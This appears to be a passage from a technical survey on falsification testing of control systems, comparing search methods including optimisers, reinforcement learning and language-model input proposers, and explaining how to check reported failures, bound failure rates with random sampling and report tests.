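SOAR, a two-stage method, found no falsifying inputs for any of the five learned cruise and fuel controllers. On lane keeping, it succeeded in every run and needed the fewest simulations for the PPO controller, averaging 7.1 against 10.9 for Nelder-Mead. It also had the most successes on the conventional fuel controller, but its 11 successes are not meaningfully more than annealing's 9.

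The results in the table follow the toolbox more closely than the search method, so they may not mean that two-stage search is worse on learned controllers. On the TD3 cruise controller and both learned fuel controllers, the two Breach methods succeeded at least sometimes and the two S-TaLiRo methods, annealing and SOAR, never did. On the conventional fuel controller it was the other way round. Annealing and SOAR work very differently, so a shared cause such as the input signals or starting samples seems more likely than a weakness in both algorithms. Running all four optimisers in one toolbox would test this.

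We probably can't learn much about Nelder-Mead from its perfect scores on the two fuel controllers either, because it needed only 6.8 and 6.1 simulations on average. If Breach started with corners and quasi-random samples here, as it did in the 2020 competition, it found these violations before local search began. In that case, a single corner test might have done as well as the best optimiser. On the TD3 cruise controller, the average was 107.9 simulations, so local search may have contributed.

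The falsification experiment has no random baseline. Song and colleagues say they included only systems that never violated the requirement in 100 random simulations, which would make Nelder-Mead's quick successes more impressive. But three controllers failed on every first simulation, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

The page *RQ2* on the project's website suggests that learned controllers may create more local minima and non-differentiable points, which would make the search harder. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because each learned controller also differs from the conventional one in how well it meets the requirement. A low falsification rate may just mean that there are fewer failures to find.

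### Reinforcement learning as the search method

Reinforcement learning can also generate the test inputs. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent builds the input signal step by step during a run. At each step, it observes the system's state, chooses the next input value and receives a reward based on the requirement. If the finished run violates the requirement, the search stops. Otherwise the agent starts another run, using what it has learned. Each training run is also a test, so training is already counted in the simulation budget.

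CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, uses one network to choose inputs and another to predict future reward. Its reward comes from a monitor that estimates how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation. CRLFal therefore gets feedback during the run, which should help when changing the inputs has little or no effect on the robustness of the whole run.

The results for two-stage search cover 16 requirements, ten for the automatic transmission and six for the chain of cars. It succeeded in 158 of 160 attempts, with a limit of 100 simulations per attempt. The table compares it with three other methods, which could each use 1,500 simulations. All results are for fixed signals, and the mean number of simulations is in brackets.

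| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (1.0) |
| Stay in first gear after shifting | 10 (20.5) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (36.4) |
| Stay in fourth gear after shifting | 10 (47.9) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (161.0) |
| Engine below 3,000 implies speed below 50 | 10 (472.2) | 10 (252.4) | 10 (53.3) | 9 (316.7) |

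CRLFal's advantage was largest where random sampling did poorly. On the nested requirement for the chain of cars, CRLFal succeeded in eight attempts and random sampling in none. CRLFal had a higher mean than random sampling on only three of the 16 requirements, all of them easy.

It is less clear how much of this comes from learning. On four of the requirements for the chain of cars, CRLFal needed a median of at most five simulations. If the agent chooses one pair of throttle and brake values for each of the 20 segments, five runs give it 100 decisions to learn from, and a single training batch contains 64. It can hardly have learned much by then. The untrained network probably produces signals that cause failures, for instance by holding the throttle near one end of its range. Running CRLFal with learning switched off would show how much training adds.

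CRLFal has no results on the magnet or the steam condenser, so the competition doesn't show how it would do on learned controllers.

### Language models that propose inputs

A language model can use information that numerical optimisers don't, such as the names of the signals. For example, if the inputs are called "throttle" and "brake" and the requirement limits speed, the model can first try high throttle with no braking.

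Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built this idea into a tool called LLM-Falsifier. Its prompt contains the requirement, the input names and ranges, and the ten most recent inputs, each with its robustness, output values, and the moment that determined the robustness. The model proposes one input at a time, and the tool simulates it and adds the result to the prompt.

With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and 100 simulations per attempt, the tool ranked first on 14 of 21 competition requirements, including two ties. However, the best tool from the 2025 competition had needed fewer than eight simulations on 11 of those 14, so there was little room for improvement. The tool improved more on a requirement that all five cars in the chain keep a minimum gap, where the average number of simulations fell from 110.5 to 9.0.

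The tool did poorly on most of the requirements with learned controllers. It found a violation of the 3% version of the magnet requirement in one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations, and found none for the 4% version or the steam condenser. On the 3% version, random sampling would have succeeded in about nine of ten attempts with the same limit of 100 simulations, if it searched comparable signals. Knowing that an input is a magnet's reference position is much less useful to the model than knowing that it is a throttle.

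The exception was the magnet's third requirement, which the tool violated on its first simulation in every attempt. A smaller model did the same with a prompt that left out the signal names and the requirement, so it can't have derived the answer from the physics. A simple first guess, such as a constant signal, may be enough. Random sampling of separate control points almost never produces a constant signal, but a numerical search could easily try a few first.

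GLLMPro prompts OpenAI's GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time and discards duplicates and invalid ones before simulation. GPT-5's output identifies the earlier test that each proposal builds on, so an engineer can check afterwards whether the search was exploring new regions or refining old candidates. On the 4% version of the magnet requirement with fixed signals, GLLMPro succeeded in all ten attempts and ForeSee in five. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

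This doesn't necessarily contradict LLM-Falsifier's failures on the same magnet. GLLMPro's median on the 4% version was 160 simulations, so at least half of its attempts would have failed with a limit of 100. The two tools also used different models and signals.

GLLMPro didn't always beat random sampling. It needed more than three times as many simulations on the fourth-gear requirement, and it failed once on a requirement that random sampling violated in every attempt.

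These benchmarks may also have been in the language models' training data. The transmission model has been public for about a decade, and the magnet is based on an example from MathWorks, which makes Simulink. The competition reports describe how to cause some of the failures. For the 120 speed limit, ATheNA's published scoring function rewards high throttle and low brake, the solution the language models found immediately.

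The results don't show whether the models remembered such solutions or worked them out. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed the signal names and the requirement from the prompt, a smaller model's average on the 120 speed limit rose from 1.4 simulations to 25.2. The names and requirement therefore help, but they could do so by prompting either reasoning or recall. The reports also publish approximate throttle values for the first-gear requirement, yet LLM-Falsifier never violated it, so it evidently either didn't recall that solution or couldn't turn it into a working input.

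Testing the model on systems built after its training would settle the matter. The program that made the competition's synthetic systems can generate new ones, but their signals have no physical meaning. A fairer test would need new systems with meaningful signal names and an expert's first guess as a baseline. If an engineer would also try full throttle first, the model saves the engineer some thinking but doesn't search any better.

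The low simulation counts don't necessarily save time either. On the automatic transmission, each step with gpt-5-mini took 81.8 seconds on average. For the requirement that links an engine speed below 3,000 to a car speed below 35, the tool needed 3.3 simulations and random sampling needed 74.4. If the language model accounted for nearly all of the 81.8 seconds, random sampling would be faster whenever a simulation took less than about four seconds. If each simulation took an hour, the language model would add little to the total time.

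Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest combining a language model for exploration with a numerical optimiser for fine adjustments. This would be a two-stage search with the language model as the global stage. The 3% version of the magnet requirement would be a good first test, since the language model did badly on it alone and random sampling is a strong baseline.

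## What a found or missing failure shows

A reported failure can be false even when the search program works correctly. Errors can come from the simulator, the file that stores the input or the program that computes robustness, and an engineer can rule out most of them with a few extra simulations. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because the strength of that evidence depends on the method used to select inputs.

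### Checking a reported failure

The checks are easiest to do in this order:

1. Run the saved input on the original simulator, with the real controller in the loop. This exposes failures that exist only in a surrogate, and it shows whether the saved file is enough to reproduce the failure.
2. Confirm that every value in the file is allowed, including the initial state and the times at which the input changes.
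3. Recompute robustness from the recorded output, using a different program from the one that guided the search.
4. Repeat the simulation with a smaller solver step and with slightly rounded inputs.
5. Decide whether a violation of this size matters for the physical system.

In the 2026 competition, the throttle angle in some fuel-control tests had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The reference checker rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs because the submitted files contained an angle of exactly 61.2. Khandait and colleagues found that the simulated angles were slightly lower and had been rounded up because the files stored them with limited precision. The difference matters because the controller switches to another mode at 61.2 degrees. An engineer can avoid the problem by saving inputs at full precision, or by rounding them away from the limit and simulating the rounded inputs.

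When two programs give different robustness results, either could be wrong. Part-X reported ten violations of one requirement on the chain of cars, and the checker confirmed nine of them. Khandait and colleagues still plan to look for bugs in the checker.

The solver step matters because a simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps, and each step adds an error. The plant from the earlier descent example, ẋ = −x + w, reaches 0.63212 after one second if it starts at 0 with w = 1. With a limit of 0.633, the plant would satisfy the requirement. The next table shows the results from Euler's method, the simplest solver, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step.

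| Solver step in seconds | Final state | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.63397 | −0.00097 |
| 0.005 | 0.63304 | −0.00004 |
| 0.0025 | 0.63258 | 0.00042 |
| Exact solution | 0.63212 | 0.00088 |

With the two larger solver steps, the simulation shows a violation that the plant doesn't have. Halving the step from 0.01 to 0.005 changes robustness by 0.00093, far more than the remaining violation of 0.00004, so the engineer shouldn't trust the verdict. This test should vary only the solver's step. The controller's sampling interval is part of the design, so changing it would test a different system.

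The violation that Yaghoubi and Fainekos found on their small mathematical system had a robustness of only −0.00000077. On the plant in the table, Euler's method would need steps of about four millionths of a second to keep its error below that size. Better solvers need far fewer steps, but common tolerance settings still allow larger errors. Even if the number is exact, the violation is guaranteed to persist only under disturbances smaller than 0.00000077, and most physical sensors are less accurate than that.

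However, the tiny margin may come from the search method, because the descent aims for the boundary itself. Before dismissing such a failure, an engineer should continue the descent with a target further inside the violating region. If robustness falls to −0.5, solver error is no longer a plausible explanation. If it stays near zero, the system can reach its limit but apparently not go far past it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much safety margin the limit already includes.

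### False failures from a surrogate

ARIsTEO builds the first of these checks into its search. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues designed it for models that can take hours per simulation (*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, 2019). Its loop is similar to FalConN's. ARIsTEO simulates one input on the original model, fits a surrogate to the result and searches the surrogate for a falsifying input. It then simulates that input on the original model. If the input doesn't violate the requirement there, ARIsTEO adds the new run to the data, refits the surrogate and searches again.

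One of the surrogates they use predicts each output from recent outputs and inputs. With two of each, it has the form

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−k) + b₂u(t−k−1)

where y is the output, u is the input, k is a delay and the fitting procedure chooses the four coefficients. Suppose the first run contains only gentle driving. The surrogate might predict that full throttle takes a car to 125 km/h, when air resistance keeps the original model to 117. With a limit of 120, this is a false failure. Refitting on the new run lowers the prediction at high speed, but a linear formula can't reproduce air resistance exactly, so it may become less accurate at low speed.

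On a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate, ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements that Menghi and colleagues tested, in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo, which searched the original model directly, found none in four hours, but it had time for only about three simulations. Its failure therefore reflects the slow simulation more than the quality of its search.

Menghi and colleagues also report that ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo on average across five smaller models. Their detailed results show that this is a difference in percentage points and that most of it comes from the automatic transmission model, where ARIsTEO succeeded in about 95% of runs and S-TaLiRo in about 8%. Across the other four models, the average difference was about 8 points.

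The loop corrects surrogate errors only when the surrogate wrongly predicts a failure. One simulation of the original model exposes the error, and the result improves the next surrogate. But if the surrogate wrongly predicts that a dangerous input is safe, that prediction does not lead ARIsTEO to simulate the input, and the error can go unnoticed. A surrogate search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence that the original system is safe.

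### What 1,500 random draws can show

Independent random draws do support a numerical conclusion when none of them fails. Let p be the share of failures under the distribution that produced the draws. One draw passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

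For n = 1,500, p is 0.20%. The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 simulations, or 64 hours at the 7.7 seconds per run that one of the learned cruise controllers needed.

The 95% means that if the true share were above 0.2%, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure. The probability that the share is below 0.2% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test.

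The bound also depends on how the inputs were drawn. In the competition's fixed format, random sampling never found a violation of the 120 speed limit in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. With 15,000 independent draws, the share of failures among inputs drawn this way is below about 0.02%. Yet a driver can cause the violation by holding the throttle fully open, which random control points almost never do. To estimate how often a system will fail in use, an engineer has to draw inputs from a realistic model of its use.

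In a two-stage search, only the independent random draws count towards the bound. The illustrative schedule for 1,500 simulations has 160 random inputs at the start and 300 later, so if the whole search finds no failure, those 460 draws give a bound of 0.65%. The schedule's 40 corner inputs may be good tests, but they don't lower the bound.

### Why guided samples don't give the same bound

Suppose that 1% of inputs fail, all in one corner of the input space. A hill-climbing search that starts elsewhere can spend 1,500 simulations around a local minimum above zero without finding a failure. Applying the formula to those simulations would give a bound of 0.2%, a fifth of the true share. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) attribute this problem to the uneven sampling that makes guided methods fast, which may leave parts of the space almost untested.

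The share of failures among an optimiser's samples doesn't estimate how often the system fails. On the aircraft benchmark, about half of FlexiFal's last 100 inputs caused failures, but it drew them from boxes it had selected because failures seemed likely there. An optimiser that keeps trying small variations of one failing input could reach a share close to 100% on a system that almost never fails.

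If an engineer runs the same complete local search from 100 independent random seeds and none reaches a failure, the formula with n = 100 gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the size of the basin. This bound holds only if the search runs from every seed, not just from those with low robustness. Random draws are better for bounding the failure share itself, because the same number of simulations would give a much lower bound.

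### How Part-X estimates the volume of failures

Part-X tries to estimate the failure share from guided samples by using a model for the inputs it hasn't simulated. At the start, the whole input space is one undecided box. With the competition's settings, each round has the following steps:

1. Cut every undecided box in half along a randomly chosen control point.
2. Make sure that each new box contains at least 20 simulated inputs, and choose 20 more by expected improvement.
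3. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the results in each box.
4. At many random points in the box, calculate the limits μ − 1.96σ and μ + 1.96σ from the model. If even the lowest of the lower limits is positive, classify the box as satisfying. If even the highest of the upper limits is negative, classify it as violating. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
5. Divide 50 more simulations among the classified boxes, with more for those where the model predicts more failures. Return a box to the undecided group if the updated model no longer supports its label.

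If the lowest predicted mean in a box is 3 and the standard deviation is 1 everywhere, the lowest limit is 1.04 and Part-X classifies the box as satisfying. With a standard deviation of 2, the lowest limit is −0.92 and Part-X keeps splitting the box. It stops after 2,000 simulations or when no box is left to split.

The basic estimate of the failure share is the volume of the violating boxes divided by the volume of the whole space. Khandait also tests an estimate based on the Gaussian processes' predictions, which can count part of an undecided box. On a two-dimensional mathematical function with an input area of 100, this second estimate of the failing area was about 17.65, compared with 17.03 from 250,000 random evaluations. The random estimate should vary by only about 0.08 by chance, so the Gaussian process model was probably biased. Repeating Part-X wouldn't have revealed the bias,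 because its runs agreed closely, with a reported standard error of about 0.00002 for the average of 50. On two other functions, the estimates differed by no more than chance would explain.

Pedrielli and colleagues base their theory on five assumptions:

- The input space is closed and bounded.
- Robustness is bounded.
- The space divides into regions of positive volume, and robustness is smooth within each.
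- The parameters of each Gaussian process, such as its length scales, are known.
- The initial samples in each box produce a model that passes cross-validation, a test on data left out of the fitting.

In practice, Part-X has to estimate the parameters from simulations, and an engineer can't confirm from samples alone that robustness is smooth. The infinite values in the fourth-gear example would also violate the assumption that robustness is bounded.

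Even when the assumptions hold, a label can be wrong. A box counts as satisfying even if every lower limit in it is just above zero, in which case the model gives each input a failure probability of nearly 2.5%. The formal guarantee is also loose for small samples. At 95% confidence, the formula for a single box allows an error rate of at least 28% after 40 simulations.

### The competition figures for Part-X

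In the 2026 competition, only Part-X provided bounds on the falsifying volume, and its results came from the 2025 edition. Khandait and colleagues publish these results without a detailed analysis, but they can be roughly checked against the results for random sampling. The table uses the fixed signal format, and its last column estimates the failure share by dividing random failures by all random simulations, including those in unsuccessful attempts.

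| Requirement | Part-X successes in ten | Part-X 95% bounds on failure share | Share from random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 10 | 0 to 0.056% | below 0.02% |
| Stay in second gear after shifting | 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| Engine below 3,000 implies speed below 50 | 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% | 0.2% |
| Magnet, 3% tolerance | 10 | 0 to 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Chain of cars, minimum gaps | 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
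| Chain of cars, nested requirement on gaps | 0 | 0 to 0 | below 0.02% |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 0 to 0.0027% | no result |

Part-X's bounds on the share of failing inputs are consistent with random sampling for the speed limit and the magnet, but some of its other bounds are clearly wrong. It found a violation of the second-gear requirement in all ten attempts, yet both bounds for that requirement are zero. For the requirement linking an engine speed below 3,000 to a car speed below 50, the lower bound of 3.4% is too high. At that share, random sampling should have needed about 29 simulations on average to find a failure, but it needed 472.

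The zeros may occur because Part-X found failures in boxes it never classified as violating. If the bounds count only violating boxes, those failures add nothing to the volume. High dimension makes this more likely. Each new box needs at least 20 simulations, so a budget of 2,000 allows at most about 100 boxes, and most boxes for the chain of cars must therefore span the full range of most of its forty control points.

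A bound of zero is especially misleading when Part-X finds no failure. Part-X found none for the nested requirement on the chain of cars, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found failures that the checker confirmed. The upper bound of 0.0027% for the steam condenser therefore isn't strong evidence of safety. For now, an engineer who wants a bound on the share of inputs that fail is better off using independent random draws for the bound and Part-X to decide where to look next.

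### Continuing after the first failure

Most falsification tools stop at the first violation, which tends to be one their search method reaches easily. That violation shows little about other failures. For example, a cruise controller that brakes too late when the car ahead stops suddenly may also accelerate too early when that car speeds up, and fixing one fault may not fix the other.

Grouping falsifying inputs by what happened in the run is more useful than counting them, because one fault can produce thousands of nearly identical inputs. The groups can be based on which part of the requirement failed, when it failed, which modes the system went through and what state it was in just before the failure. Two throttle signals that look different may cause the same late gear shift, in which case they belong in one group.

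The simplest way to look for new groups of failures is to start local searches from fresh random seeds, rejecting any seeds close to known failures. When the requirement joins several parts with "and", the search can drop each part once it has found a violation of it. ConBO-LS does this with whole requirements, continuing with those it hasn't yet falsified. Kundu and colleagues' FlexiFal has a setting for the number of failures to find, though its competition entry stopped at one.

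Another option is to add a penalty near known failures. If the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the search could minimise

ρ + 10 · max(0, 1 − d/0.2)

where ρ is the robustness and d is the distance to the nearest known failure. A candidate with robustness −2 at a distance of 0.05 gets a score of 5.5, so the search moves away from it. At a distance of 0.2 or more, the penalty is zero. The penalty should affect only the choice of the next input, because a candidate with negative robustness is still a failure. If the radius is too large, it can also steer the search away from a different fault nearby.

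The groups found so far give some indication of how many are missing. Suppose 20 local searches from independent random seeds end in failures, 17 of them in one group, two in a second and one in a third. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new group is the number of groups seen exactly once divided by the number of failures, so here it is about 1 in 20. This applies only if every search uses the same method and none avoids earlier failures. Even a low estimate doesn't rule out a missing group with a tiny basin.

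After fixing a fault, the engineer should rerun all the saved failures and then search again. Retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs far from the ones that failed, so earlier passes and bounds don't apply to the new controller.

### What a test report should record

The competition asks teams to submit the initial conditions, the complete input signal, the expected verdict and, where available, the robustness. Output signals and timing are optional. That is enough to check a single failure, but another engineer needs more to judge a whole search:

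- the versions of the plant model, the controller's weights, the simulator and the search tool
- the exact requirement, including its time windows and whether each limit is strict
- the allowed ranges, the number and timing of the control points, and the rule for filling in the signal between them
- the solver, its step size or error tolerance, and the results of repeating each failure with other settings
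- all simulations used, including training, pilot runs and unsuccessful attempts, with the random seeds and stopping rules
- which simulations were independent random draws, and from what distribution
- the lowest robustness reached by each local search, and where the search started and ended
- the groups of failures found, with one saved and independently checked input for each

For the illustrative schedule, an engineer could describe an unsuccessful search like this: "We found no violation in 460 independent inputs drawn uniformly from ten control points, so at 95% confidence fewer than 0.65% of such inputs fail. We found none in another 1,040 corner and guided simulations, where the lowest robustness was 0.3. We did not test inputs that change faster than the control points allow."
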